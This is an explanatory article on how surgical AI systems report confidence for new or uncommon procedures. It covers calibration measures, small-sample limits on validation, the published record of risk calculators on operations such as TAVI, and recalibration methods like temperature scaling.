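# Confidence Reporting in Surgical AI When a Procedure Is New

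## What does surgical AI do, and why is a new procedure hard for it?

Surgical decision-support systems are computer programs that help a surgical team judge a patient's risk, navigate the anatomy or answer a question during an operation. Most now use machine learning. Developers collect recorded cases, pair each with a correct answer (such as an expert's outline of an artery, or whether the patient survived the year) and adjust a mathematical model until its outputs match those answers. The model's *training distribution* is the range of patients, procedures, equipment and images its training data came from. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is a case that differs from that range in a way that may make the model unreliable. Many models also attach a *confidence score* to an output, which estimates how likely the output is to be correct. When a procedure is new, surgeons have little experience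 to judge that score against, and developers have had few cases to use in making it accurate.

### Four kinds of system

Clinicians use risk predictors before the operation. A Danish tool, the subject of the University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025), predicts whether a patient will be alive a year after surgery for colorectal cancer. Its developers built it from the registry records of 18,403 patients, checked it on another 806 and then used it to plan care for 194, according to *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*. The tool sorted patients into four risk groups, and the higher groups received more intensive care around the operation. Severe complications affected 19.1% of these patients, against 28.0% under standard care. This was a before-and-after comparison without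 randomisation, so other changes may explain part of the gap. The tool's score refers to an outcome, and because a single patient either lives or dies, checking a stated 10% risk of death requires following a group of similar patients for a year.

During the operation, a system may draw an *overlay*, meaning markings on the live surgical image. Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room*, describe GoNoGoNet, which colours safe and dangerous areas for cutting during keyhole removal of the gallbladder. Its developers trained it on areas that experts had marked. For this type of overlay, the model usually computes the probability that each pixel is part of a given structure or zone. A high-definition frame has about two million pixels, so the display has to summarise these probabilities. Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *First-in-human evaluation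 of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation...*, tested a pituitary overlay that shows labels such as "Sella: 92%" (the sella is the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland). That figure is the average probability across the pixels the model has classified as sella. The average leaves out any part of the sella that the model missed, so 92% does not mean that the outline is 92% accurate, and Khan and colleagues warn against reading it that way.

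Navigation systems show where an instrument is. Acclarent's TruDi does this in sinus surgery. It tracks a magnetic sensor in the instrument's tip and displays the tip's location on the patient's earlier CT or MRI scan, according to a filing with the US Food and Drug Administration that Innolitics reproduces. Acclarent later added machine learning in a software package for planning and guidance, which it announced in Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology*. Because a navigation system estimates position, its confidence is naturally expressed as a distance. A useful statement would be "the tip is within 2 mm of the point shown, with 95% probability". Innolitics' summary of another TruDi filing lists tests of location accuracy.

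Question-answering models take an image and a question and return text. In *When to Trust the Answer*, Carlini, Pierantozzi and colleagues (2025) tested five such models, including SurgicalGPT, on recorded operations, with questions such as where the clip applier is. The confidence score applies to the sentence the model returns, and one way to calculate it is to ask the same question repeatedly and measure how closely the answers agree. Carlini and colleagues had each model generate 20 answers per question and counted close agreement as high confidence. Twenty answers can agree and still all be wrong, or all respond to something the surgeon did not ask.

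### What a confidence score can get wrong

*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 90% of the outputs given 90% confidence are correct. *Discrimination* means that more reliable outputs get higher scores. A model can have either without the other. The table below uses invented figures for two overlays that each draw 100 outlines and each get 75 right.

| Overlay | Outlines | Confidence shown | Correct |
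|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 99% | 45 (90%) |
| A | 50 | 90% | 30 (60%) |
| B | 100 | 75% | 75 (75%) |

Overlay A discriminates because its 99% outlines are better than its 90% ones, but both figures are too high. Overlay B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which outline to doubt. Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Overlay A has an AUROC of 0.70, and Overlay B has an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

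Calibration has had much less attention in surgery. *Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support* (Buchanan, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 113 studies of AI for video of general surgery and counted 41 performance measures. Most studies used accuracy and related measures, which show how often a model is right but not whether it is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence.

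A low score can also have two different causes. For example, a model might give 60% for both halves of a single frame from a gallbladder operation. On the left, blood covers the place where the artery should run. On the right, the tissue is clean and in focus, but the camera is viewing it from an angle that no training video used. The doubt on the left is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from ambiguity in the case itself. More training data would not remove it, though suctioning away the blood might. *Uncertainty and Energy based Loss Guided Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025) puts occlusion and blur in this class. The doubt on the right is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from too little relevant data or knowledge. Recordings from the new angle could reduce it.

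Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025), a survey, classes differences between patients' anatomy as aleatoric. But *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) uses a patient with mirrored organs as its example of a case missing from the training data, which sounds epistemic. Both seem defensible, because ordinary variation remains however many patients a developer collects data from, while a very rare layout of organs is a gap in that data.

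A new procedure mainly adds epistemic uncertainty, which a confidence score can easily miss. The model computes its score from patterns it learned in old cases. That training doesn't control what score the model gives an image unlike any of them, and the score may well be high.

### Ways a case can be new

Sometimes the operation itself is new. *Femoropopliteal bypass* carries blood around a blocked artery in the thigh, and surgeons normally reach the artery through a cut in the groin. *Endoscopic Femoropopliteal Bypass Surgery Without Groin Incision* describes a robot-assisted version that avoids this cut. The team had tried it only in cadavers. Even training a model on recordings of those trials would not prepare it for the bleeding in live surgery, because cadavers do not bleed.

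More often the operation is familiar but the equipment has changed. A new camera changes colour, sharpness and field of view, and a new instrument puts an unfamiliar shape in front of the anatomy. There is little evidence that models cope with these changes. Buchanan and colleagues found only one study that showed a model working with several different endoscope systems.

A patient can also make a case new to the AI, by having unusual anatomy, such as those mirrored organs, or by belonging to a group that the training data left out. Mascagni and colleagues point out that existing surgical datasets come mostly from a few academic centres in high-income countries. Severity of disease matters too. Buchanan and colleagues give the example of a model that grades how difficult an operation will be. If its developers trained it mainly on patients with little inflammation, it can reach high accuracy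 by predicting an easy operation nearly every time, and then miss the gangrenous gallbladder.

These differences break a model in different ways. Write *x* for the input and *y* for the right answer. In covariate shift, which Kompa and colleagues define, the mix of inputs P(*x*) changes while the relation P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. A new camera is roughly an example, since it changes the images but not the anatomy they show. In label shift, the frequency of the answers P(*y*) changes, but the inputs that go with each answer, P(*x*|*y*), keep the same distribution; a hospital that treats more advanced disease might be an example. A new operation can change the relation P(*y*|*x*) itself. A risk model may have learned the chance of death after open surgery for patients with a weak heart, and that chance may be different when the incision is a tenth of the length. The model can then give a wrong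 figure even for a patient whose records look entirely ordinary.

Something can also be new to a model when it is routine for surgeons. During gallbladder removal, surgeons sometimes take an X-ray of the bile ducts or explore the main duct for stones. Both are established practice, but Buchanan and colleagues found that few of the models that divide the operation into steps included them. Even a reworded question can cause trouble. Carlini and colleagues reworded 35 standard questions without changing the images or correct answers, so that "Where is clip applier located?" became "Where is the clip applier currently positioned within the surgical field?" A surgeon would barely notice the difference, but SurgicalGPT's score for matching the words of the reference answer fell from 0.620 to 0.373 out of 1. The rewording also made confidence measures less reliable. For PitVQA, another of the models,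 an existing measure of agreement separated right answers from wrong with an AUROC of 0.886 before the rewording and 0.588 after it, which is not far above chance. Carlini and colleagues' own measure, which also considers whether an answer fits the question, fell less, from 0.914 to 0.760.

The reverse happens when a surgeon changes technique. *Transition From Microscopic to Endoscopic Transsphenoidal Surgery* (Engin, Tomakin and colleagues, 2026) reports a team's first ten pituitary operations with an endoscope, a thin camera passed through the nose. The team was experienced with the microscope, so the endoscopic view was new to them. It would be ordinary for a model with a hundred endoscopic recordings in its training data, at least if the hospital's camera and patients resembled those in the recordings. So how routine a case seems to a surgeon is a poor guide to whether the model's score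 can be trusted.

### How few cases there are

Surgical video is no longer scarce overall. *SurgAtlas* (2026), a dataset of open and keyhole operations, contains 2,391 hours. But the supply is very uneven. *Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding* (Carstens, Vasisht and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 188 studies of AI for video of keyhole abdominal surgery, and 59% of them dealt with gallbladder removal. Even for these operations, which surgeons perform every day, the median study had 40 patients, about 71% of studies used data from a single institution, and only 10% checked the model on data from elsewhere.

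A first study of something new is even smaller. The clinical study registry ISRCTN (2025) lists a target of six patients for HARMONY, which tests a handheld robot for removing pituitary tumours at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London. Surgeons perform the standard operation through the nose and may use the robot alongside their usual instruments. HARMONY does not test AI guidance. It is easy to confuse with the overlay study by Khan and colleagues at the same hospital, which also planned for six patients but enrolled eight and ran the overlay in six.

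A developer who wanted to build an overlay for operations with this robot could get at most six recordings from HARMONY. If five were used for training, one would be left for testing, and one patient is too few to check whether the model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. An hour of video at 24 frames a second contains 86,400 images, but they all show the same patient and surgeon. A model that succeeds on one frame will tend to succeed on the next, so the frames don't count as independent tests. Carstens and colleagues found that 56 of the 188 studies they reviewed had divided data by frame, which can put images of one patient in both the training and the test set and make a model look better than it is.

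### An invented example

Imagine an overlay that outlines an artery the surgeon must avoid. Its developers trained it on hundreds of videos of a standard operation. A hospital then adopts a new approach to the same organ, from a different side, and its surgeons use the overlay in their first 20 cases. The display reads 95% every time. Once the artery is exposed, the surgeons compare it with the outline, and they find the outline right in 17 cases: 7 of the first 10 and all of the next 10. (The hospital, the overlay and the figures are all invented.)

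The three wrong outlines are *silent failures*, meaning wrong guidance that continues with no sign of doubt. They are dangerous partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, such as a pulse that the surgeon can feel somewhere else. The overlay could instead have withheld the outline and displayed a notice that it had done so, which is called *abstention*. A system that abstained in 4 of the 20 cases would have an *answer rate*, the share of cases in which it gives an output, of 80%. The overlay could also have marked two candidate vessels. *Set coverage* is the share of cases in which such a set, or a range of values, contains the true answer.

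Stopping also carries risks. If the outline disappeared without notice to the surgeon, that would be *silent disengagement*. *Abrupt disengagement* means stopping at once, with or without notice, so the surgeon has no time to prepare. An outline that vanishes without warning in the middle of a cut is an example of both.

If the true rate were 95%, 19 of 20 outlines would be correct on average, but here 17 were. The score didn't help identify the three errors because it was the same in every case. The last ten outlines were all correct. The surgeons may have learned to hold the camera where the picture looked more like the training videos, or nothing may have changed and the errors happened to fall early.

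## How many cases does it take to check a confidence figure?

The overlay in the invented example displayed 95% in each of 20 operations and was right in 17 of them, or 85%. The display looks ten points too high, but the gap could be due to luck, which alone can change a count out of 20 by a lot.

### What 20 operations can show

Statisticians describe the effect of luck with a *95% confidence interval*, a range of true rates compatible with the result. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the study many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. It is unrelated to the 95% on the display. In the exact method for a simple count, the lower limit is the true rate at which 17 or more correct outlines out of 20 would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 17 or fewer would. For 17 of 20, the interval runs from about 62% to 97%.

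The hospital's data are therefore consistent with both the stated 95% and a true accuracy of 70%. An overlay with 95% accuracy would still make three or more errors in about 8% of 20-operation series, and one with 70% accuracy would get 17 or more outlines correct in about 11% of them. If the same proportion held for twice as many operations, 34 correct out of 40, the interval would narrow to between 70% and 94%, and the hospital could conclude that the displayed 95% was too high.

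A short run of operations without an error doesn't rule out a substantial error rate. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of no errors in *n* operations is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *e* gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. For 20 operations, the bound is about 14%. It takes 59 operations without an error to bring it below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. *Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support* found live tests of surgical video AI that covered between one and 51 operations each. Even 51 operations without an error would only bring the bound down to 5.7%.

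All three errors in the example came in the first ten of the 20 operations. This is weak evidence that the surgeons had learned to get better outlines, because three errors occurring at random would all fall in the first ten about 11% of the time.

### Measures of calibration, and what each one misses

Counting outcomes is enough to check a display that always shows the same number, but most models give scores that vary from case to case. Checking those scores requires measures that compare many different probabilities with what happened. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 performance measures, including the main ones for calibration. In the formulas below, *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model states for case *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and *N* is the number of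 cases. The event might be death for a risk model, and it is a correct outline for an overlay.

*Calibration-in-the-large* is the mean of *y*ᵢ minus the mean of *p*ᵢ. Medical studies often report it as a ratio of observed to expected events, O:E = Σ*y*ᵢ / Σ*p*ᵢ. The 20 operations give 17/19, or 0.89, where 1 is ideal. Because both measures use averages, opposite errors cancel. Suppose a model shows 90% for half its outputs and 70% for the other half, and is right 80% of the time in both halves. Its ratio is 1, although both figures are wrong.

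The *calibration slope* would expose that model, because it measures whether the scores are spread too widely. Researchers convert each probability to log-odds, logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fit the line

logit(P(*y* = 1)) = α + β × logit(*p*).

The slope, β, is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. The model in the last paragraph has a slope of zero. But the slope doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low overall. Van Calster and colleagues show this with ADNEX, a model used before surgery to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, close to ideal, yet there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Because the slope describes a single straight line, it can also miss errors that occur only in the middle of a model's range.

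A *reliability diagram*, or calibration plot, shows more. The usual version sorts the cases into bins by their score and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average score there. Perfect calibration lies along the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*o*ₖ − *c*ₖ|,

where bin *k* contains *n*ₖ cases with observed frequency *o*ₖ and average score *c*ₖ. Because the formula takes absolute values, an overlay that is ten points overconfident gets the same ECE as one that is ten points too modest. A surgeon working next to an artery would not regard them as equal.

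The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, (1/*N*) Σ(*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)². Lower scores are better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a poor score doesn't show which of them is poor. It also depends on how common the event is. If a fraction φ of patients die and a model gives every patient the risk φ, its Brier score is φ(1 − φ). That is 0.25 when half of the patients die and 0.0099 when 1% do, even though the model is equally uninformative in both cases.

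The table shows these measures for the invented overlays. Overlays A and B, from the previous section, each drew 100 outlines and got 75 right.

| Measure | Ideal | Overlay A | Overlay B | Overlay in the 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 1 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.75 | cannot be calculated | cannot be calculated |
| ECE | 0 | 0.195 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.214 | 0.188 | 0.138 |

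Two columns have no slope because each of those overlays always shows the same figure, and a slope can't be calculated unless the scores vary. The overlay from the 20 operations has the best Brier score, despite being miscalibrated, because it is right more often. Displaying 85% would improve its score only slightly, to 0.128. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a calibration plot with confidence intervals to any single number, partly because a model's estimates can be too high in one range and too low in another.

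### Why binned measures mislead in small samples

If 20 operations are split evenly into ten bins, each bin holds two cases, so the observed frequency in it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A perfectly calibrated model whose scores all lie very close to 85% has a true calibration error of zero, but if an analyst splits 20 of its outputs into ten bins of two, the ECE will average about 0.22. With all 20 in one bin, it will average about 0.06. Chance always raises the ECE because absolute differences can't cancel, and it raises it more when there are more bins. A developer could therefore make the same model look well or badly calibrated on a new procedure just by choosing the number of bins.

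Using fewer bins reduces the noise but averages together cases with very different scores. Researchers can instead draw a smooth curve through the data, but the curve depends on the smoothing method and is also unreliable with small samples. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19. They generated the outcomes so that the model was perfectly calibrated, but the curves still varied widely. Where the model predicted a risk below 5%, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 0 to 30%, and where it predicted 90%, from about 60% to 100%. Readers of any one of these studies could have trusted or rejected the model because of chance variation.

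### Why frames are not cases

One operation supplies thousands of video frames, but frames of the same patient aren't independent tests, and a simple formula shows how much they are worth. Suppose there are *n* frames in all, *m* from each video, and any two frames from the same video have correlation *r*. If the frames were independent, the variance of their average result would be σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of a single frame's result. But each frame is also correlated with *m* − 1 others, and this multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent frames that would give the same precision, is therefore

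*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Twenty videos of 1,000 frames make 20,000 frames. With *r* = 0.5, the formula gives 20,000/500.5, so they are equivalent to about 40 independent frames. For an accuracy of 85%, an analyst who treated all 20,000 as independent would report a margin of error of half a percentage point, when the correct margin is about 11 points. Taking 2,000 frames from each video instead of 1,000 would barely increase the effective size, which cannot exceed the number of videos divided by *r*. Adding videos from another 20 patients would double the effective size. The formula assumes the same correlation for every pair of frames, although neighbouring frames resemble each other more than distant ones. It also leaves out the similarity between operations by the same surgeon.

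Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, measured the effect on real recordings from two datasets. The first was RobustMIS, a competition to find instruments in keyhole bowel surgery, which supplied 2,231 frames from ten operations and the results of ten competing algorithms. All ten operations removed the sigmoid colon, a procedure the organisers had kept out of the training data to test the algorithms on unfamiliar surgery. The second dataset, CholecT45, consists of 45 gallbladder removals. A single model had to recognise actions in 3,946 frames, with each action defined as a combination of an instrument, a verb and a target.

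For both datasets, Reinke and colleagues calculated intervals with the bootstrap, which draws a new sample from the data at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. They did this 1,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. They drew individual frames in the naive version. In the hierarchical version, they first drew whole videos and then frames within each, so a sample could leave out a patient entirely, as would happen in a new study with different patients.

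| Dataset and measure | Hierarchical interval compared with naive interval |
|---|---|
| RobustMIS, overlap with the true outline | 2.3 times as wide |
| RobustMIS, accuracy of the boundary | 2.1 times as wide |
| CholecT45, correct action among the model's top five | 7.2 times as wide |
| CholecT45, average precision weighted by how common each action is | 10.9 times as wide |
| CholecT45, average precision with all actions equal | 13.3 times as wide |

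An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective sample size, so four times as many independent frames would halve it. A 2.3-fold widening therefore means that the 2,231 RobustMIS frames carried about as much information as 420 independent ones. Correlation between frames cannot alone explain the 13.3-fold widening on CholecT45. That dataset supplied about 88 frames per video, and even if all 88 had been identical, the formula would allow a widening of only 9.4-fold. But the formula describes a simple average, and average precision is calculated separately for 100 kinds of action. Many are rare, so some may be missing from a sample, depending on which patients it includes.

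These experiments concern accuracy rather than confidence scores, but a reliability diagram would use the same frames, so its intervals would be too narrow for the same reason. With only ten patients, even the hierarchical interval may be too narrow, because the bootstrap can only resample patients already in the data.

Few developers make the correction. Reinke and colleagues also screened 46 papers on surgical AI from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference. The median test set had 22 videos, and the smallest had two. Only one paper reported confidence intervals. A simpler check of 89 papers from the 2025 conference found similar practices. The error is worse when frames from one patient appear in both the training and test data, which Carstens and colleagues found in many studies. Reinke and colleagues demonstrated this on RobustMIS by training a model with the frames divided this way. It scored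 0.74 out of 1 for overlap on its own test frames and 0.55 on patients absent from its training data.

### Sample-size guidance, applied to a rare operation

Statisticians have worked out how many patients are needed to check a risk model. The older rules of thumb are at least 100 patients who have the event and 100 who do not, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues, who summarise these rules, regard them only as starting points. They recommend choosing how narrow the intervals should be and then calculating the sample for each measure from the expected event rate, the model's expected discrimination and the spread of its predictions. The study needs the largest of these samples. For the covid-19 model, 347 patients were enough to measure discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The O:E ratio needed 423 patients and the calibration slope needed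 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate.

The slope estimate becomes more precise only slowly as the number of events grows. In simulations with a model for blood clots in the leg, *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that the slope's 95% interval was 0.46 wide on average with 100 events and 0.33 wide with 200. With 100 events, an estimate of 1 would be consistent with slopes from roughly 0.8 to 1.2.

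A rare operation provides far fewer cases than these numbers require. For example, a hospital might perform one 20 times a year, with 5% of patients dying. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard error of the logarithm of the O:E ratio as √((1 − φ)/(*N*φ)), where φ is again the share of patients who have the event, here 0.05. The next table shows the resulting interval when the number of deaths equals the number predicted.

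| Patients | Years needed | Deaths | 95% interval around an O:E ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 0.43 to 2.35 |
| 500 | 25 | 25 | 0.68 to 1.47 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.83 to 1.21 |

So after five years, a ratio of exactly 1 would still be compatible with a model that predicts only half of the true deaths. Collecting the 100 events the rule requires would take a century, and the way surgeons perform the operation would have changed by then.

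Overlays face a similar problem, with wrong outlines as the rare event. If the true error rate in the invented example is 15%, it would take about 667 operations to collect 100 wrong outlines. A better overlay is harder to check, because an error rate of 5% would mean 2,000 operations. The slope is no easier. Sadatsafavi and colleagues give a standard error for it that depends on the spread of the scores as well as on the number of cases. For Overlay A, with 100 outlines and a slope of 0.75, it produces an interval from about 0.30 to 1.20. So the data can't show whether its scores are too extreme. (This treats the 100 outlines as coming from 100 different patients.)

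For a rare operation, a hospital has a limited number of patients, so the formulas are more useful in reverse, to calculate beforehand how precise an answer that number can give. Riley and colleagues suggest this for existing datasets and also recommend simulating calibration curves at the planned sample size to see how much they vary. Combining data from several hospitals increases the number of patients, but it raises questions better discussed with the methods for improving confidence.

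The standard calculation requires researchers to enter the model's true performance, which is what the study is meant to find out. Sadatsafavi and colleagues' Bayesian version uses a range of plausible values instead. Researchers can then calculate, for example, how many patients would give a 90% chance of an interval no wider than 0.1. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also calculate a study's value for decisions, meaning how much better off patients would be, on average, if doctors saw the new data before choosing between using the model, treating everyone and treating no one. In their example, which again concerns predicting deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, this required considerably fewer patients than measuring calibration precisely. For a new procedure, a few dozen cases may be enough to show that a model is worse than no model, but still far too few to justify displaying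 a confidence figure of 95%.

### How risk calculators have done on new and uncommon operations

Surgical risk calculators offer the best real-world evidence of how accurate stated probabilities are for unfamiliar operations. Most of these calculators are conventional statistical formulas, and the studies of them are observational, but the studies compare stated risks with actual patient deaths.

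Transcatheter aortic valve implantation (TAVI) is the clearest case. The cardiologist threads a folded replacement valve through an artery, usually from the groin, without opening the chest or stopping the heart. When TAVI was new, doctors judged its risks with scores designed for open surgery. In *Performance of Surgical Risk Scores to Predict Mortality* (2015), Silva, Caramori and colleagues tested five such scores on 418 patients who had TAVI in Brazil between 2008 and 2013. Within 30 days, 9.1% of the patients had died, while the scores' average predictions ranged from 6.5% to 20.2%. Two scores were too low and three too high, so nobody could have known beforehand whether to adjust a borrowed score up or down. The scores also failed to rank patients by risk, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.58, where 0.50 is chance. Silva and colleagues point out that the scores reflect the strain of open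 surgery, which TAVI avoids, and omit some factors that matter for TAVI patients, such as frailty.

All five scores nevertheless passed the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which was then a common check of calibration. The test groups patients by predicted risk and looks for a statistically significant gap between predicted and observed deaths. Even a large gap may not be significant in a small sample, and careless readers take this as proof of good calibration. The poor calibration was obvious when Silva and colleagues plotted the deaths by quarter of predicted risk.

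A score designed for the procedure can be wrong too. *Assessment of TVT and STS Risk Score Performances* covers 3,270 patients who had transcatheter valve replacement. The TVT score, which is specific to that procedure, predicted two and a half times as many in-hospital deaths as occurred. A smaller change in equipment can also affect a score's accuracy. Sutureless valves still require open surgery, but surgeons fix them in place with few or no stitches. In 1,126 patients who received these valves at six European centres, *Reliability of EuroSCORE II on Prediction of Thirty-Day Mortality and Long-Term Results* found fewer deaths than predicted by EuroSCORE II, a widely used European score for heart surgery.

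*External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* (Rodríguez-Lima, Garzón-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite error in 1,486 heart operations at a hospital in Bogotá, 2,600 metres above sea level. EuroSCORE II predicted that 3.1% of patients would die, and 7.9% did. The score ranked patients acceptably, with an AUROC of 0.736, and its calibration slope was 1.04, so almost all of the error was in the overall level of predicted risk. The worst ratios of actual to predicted deaths were in the less common operations, including 53 on the aorta in the chest.

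| Operation | Patients | Calculator | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAVI, Brazil | 418 | EuroSCORE I | 20.2% | 9.1% | 0.45 |
| TAVI, Brazil | 418 | STS score | 14.7% | 9.1% | 0.62 |
| TAVI, Brazil | 418 | EuroSCORE II | 6.5% | 9.1% | 1.40 |
| Transcatheter valve replacement | 3,270 | TVT score | 3.5% | 1.4% | 0.39 |
| Sutureless valve, Europe | 1,126 | EuroSCORE II | 5.4% | 3.0% | 0.64 (the percentages give 0.56) |
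| Surgery on the thoracic aorta, Bogotá | 53 | EuroSCORE II | 4.0% | 18.9% | 4.67 |

The last row is based on ten deaths, and its 95% interval of 2.51 to 8.68 is enough to show that EuroSCORE II greatly underestimated these patients' risk of death. A small series can therefore expose a gross error, but it can't show much more. Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues found only weak evidence that the ratio differed between types of operation, and the hospital's altitude, its many urgent cases and its local care could all have contributed to the high ratio.

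The Bogotá data also show how a Brier score can be falsely reassuring. EuroSCORE II scored 0.070, where the worst possible score is 1, but this was barely better than the 0.073 it would have scored by giving every patient the same 7.9% risk. Many studies of the American College of Surgeons' NSQIP calculator, which covers a wide range of operations, treat a low Brier score as proof of good calibration. *Predicting complications of major head and neck oncological surgery*, with 107 patients, counted a score below 0.09 as accurate. A calculator that gave every patient the average risk would pass that test for any complication affecting fewer than 10% of patients. *Do Publicly Available Risk Calculators Apply to Adult Spinal Deformity Surgery?* credits another calculator, SpineSage, with good calibration based on Brier scores as low as 0.02, but also reports that most of SpineSage's predicted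 complication rates differed substantially from the observed ones.

A small study can also make a sound calculator appear to fail. Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed this with simulations in *An Examination of American College of Surgeons NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator Accuracy*, and found that very similar patients or data from only a few hospitals can each have the same effect. Studies of a new procedure usually have all three problems. By contrast, the NSQIP calculator's original evaluation in 2013 relied on Brier scores and found nothing wrong, but a closer check of 2,743,679 operations in 2016 did find errors. *Is the ACS-NSQIP Risk Calculator Accurate in Predicting Adverse Postoperative Outcomes* reported that the calculator slightly overestimated risk for the patients at lowest and highest risk and underestimated it for those in between.

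## How can confidence be improved with only a few cases?

Twenty recordings of a new operation are too few to verify a displayed confidence of 95%, but a developer can still use them to improve the estimate. The developer can correct the model's scores with a formula, combine the new cases with results from related procedures, or replace the single answer with a set of answers or a range of positions wide enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate. Each method makes up for missing cases by assuming that the new procedure has something in common with cases already measured.

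### Correcting the scores

Recalibration applies a formula to a model's scores without changing the model. The simplest version is *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, the temperature *T*. A score of 99% has log-odds of ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.60. If *T* is 2, the log-odds become 2.30, which is a score of about 91%. The same temperature turns 95% into 81% and doesn't change 50%. If a model chooses among several answers, the formula raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add to 1.

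*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made the method popular for AI. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace it to a 1958 test of calibration by the statistician David Cox, which medical researchers still use. Developers choose *T* using a *calibration set*, a group of cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. They pick the temperature that makes those answers most probable.

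The invented overlay displayed 95% in all 20 operations and was right in 17. The best-fitting temperature is 1.7, which changes the display to 85%. With only the first ten operations, seven of them outlined correctly, the developers would have chosen 3.5 and a display of 70%. Using only the last ten would be worse because they contain no errors, so the fit keeps improving as the temperature falls towards zero and the display approaches 100%. Such a run could easily happen by luck, since an overlay that is right 85% of the time will get ten outlines in a row right about 20% of the time.

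Mattei and Loureiro warn that recalibrating on a small set of cases in which the model made no errors makes overconfidence worse. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that recalibration can never raise the model's confidence. Another is smoothing, which in its simplest form adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Ten successes in 10 cases then become 11 in 12, or 92%.

*Logistic recalibration* adds a second parameter. It fits the same line that researchers use to measure the calibration slope, α + β × logit(*p*), and replaces each score with the probability the line gives. The constant α can move all the scores up or down together, which a temperature can't do. The table shows the results of both methods for Overlay A, which drew 50 outlines at each of two scores.

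| Score shown | Correct | After temperature scaling (*T* = 2.6) | After logistic recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 90% | 60% | 70% | 60% |

Logistic recalibration fits perfectly here only because a line with two parameters can pass through any two points. Suppose the developers had only ten outlines, five at each score, and the true rates were still 90% and 60%. All five outlines scored 99% would be correct in 59% of such samples, and logistic recalibration would then raise that score to 100%. A single temperature would raise it to 100% only if all ten outlines were correct, which would happen in fewer than 5% of samples.

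Larger experiments on ordinary photographs show the same effect. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared temperature scaling with matrix scaling, in which the score for each possible answer can affect every other. With 100 categories, matrix scaling had 10,100 parameters to fit using 5,000 calibration images. One model's expected calibration error fell from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling but rose to 25.5% with matrix scaling. With ten categories, matrix scaling did little harm.

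The number of cases limits how flexible a calibration method can be. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) cut the calibration set for a photo classifier from 5,000 images to 250. The error after temperature scaling rose from 0.011 to 0.024, while the error after a more flexible method rose from 0.010 to 0.035. Even 250 cases would be a large number for a new operation. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) got substantial gains from more flexible formulas by using regularisation, which keeps the extra parameters near default values unless the data strongly support others. With ten cases, though, the fitted formula would stay close to the default.

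If there are only enough cases to fit one parameter, the developer has to choose it according to how the scores are likely to be wrong. In the Bogotá heart operations, EuroSCORE II had a nearly ideal calibration slope but predicted that 3.1% of patients would die when 7.9% did. Adding a constant of roughly 1 to every patient's log-odds would correct most of this. A temperature of 1.4 would also turn 3.1% into 7.9%, but it would lower a 70% risk to 65%, even though the high risks also needed to be raised.

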